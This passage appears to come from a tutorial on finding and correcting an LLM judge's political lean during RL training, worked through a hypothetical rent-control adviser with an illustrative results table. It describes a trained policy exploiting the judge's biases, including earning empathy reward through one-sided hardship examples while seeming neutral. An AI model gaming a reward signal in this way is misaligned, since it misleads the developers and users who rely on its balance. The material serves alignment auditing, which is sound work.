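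After any correction, the auditor should repeat the full before-and-after comparison on the trained policy, including topics that the correction didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing with two different starting policies. Best-of-N selection or a short training run can give an early warning before the developer starts a full run.

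### A worked choice for the adviser

The council first has to choose a target. It decides that the adviser should report the evidence on rents and building, explain how rent control would affect current tenants, future tenants and landlords, and recommend neither side. If a resident asks for the case for or against rent control, the adviser should argue it well. Restoring the original stances would not meet this target, because the starting policy took a side in 80% of its answers.

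The developer then looks for the source of the judge's 0.2-point lean. When the developer removes the rubric item "explains how the policy would protect tenants", the lean falls to 0.08. Nobody meant that item as a political choice, so the developer rewrites it to cover all three groups. The remaining 0.08 is still too much, since at β = 0.1 it would move an evenly split adviser to 69% support.

The developer still has the starting policy, so it retrains from there instead of trying to repair the finished adviser:

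1. Fine-tune the starting policy on answers that lay out both sides, plus equal numbers of requested arguments for and against. After this step, 85% of its answers to plain questions are neutral.
2. Measure how the judge scores neutral answers. Suppose it scores them 0.1 below opposing ones of equal quality. Uncorrected, this would cut the neutral share from 85% to at most 68% at β = 0.1.
3. During reinforcement learning, add 0.1 to neutral answers and subtract 0.08 from supporting ones. Use Dr GRPO, and a stance classifier unrelated to the judge.
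4. Repeat the full comparison.

The comparison might come out like this:

| Share of answers | Starting policy | Original training | Corrected training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend rent control | 40% | 62% | 9% |
| Recommend neither side | 20% | 18% | 83% |
| Recommend against it | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Describe a family facing eviction | 30% | 34% | 61% |
| Describe someone unable to find a home | 28% | 21% | 14% |

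The recommendations now meet the council's target, but the examples have become much more one-sided. The judge probably rewards empathy, and the adviser's examples can earn that reward without the adviser taking a stance. The developer should write neutral answers that differ only in whose hardship they describe, measure the judge's preference between them, correct it and run the comparison again. If the budget doesn't cover another full run, the best-supported fallback is a second round of SFT on neutral answers with balanced examples, as long as the developer also checks that the adviser's accuracy and writing haven't got worse.
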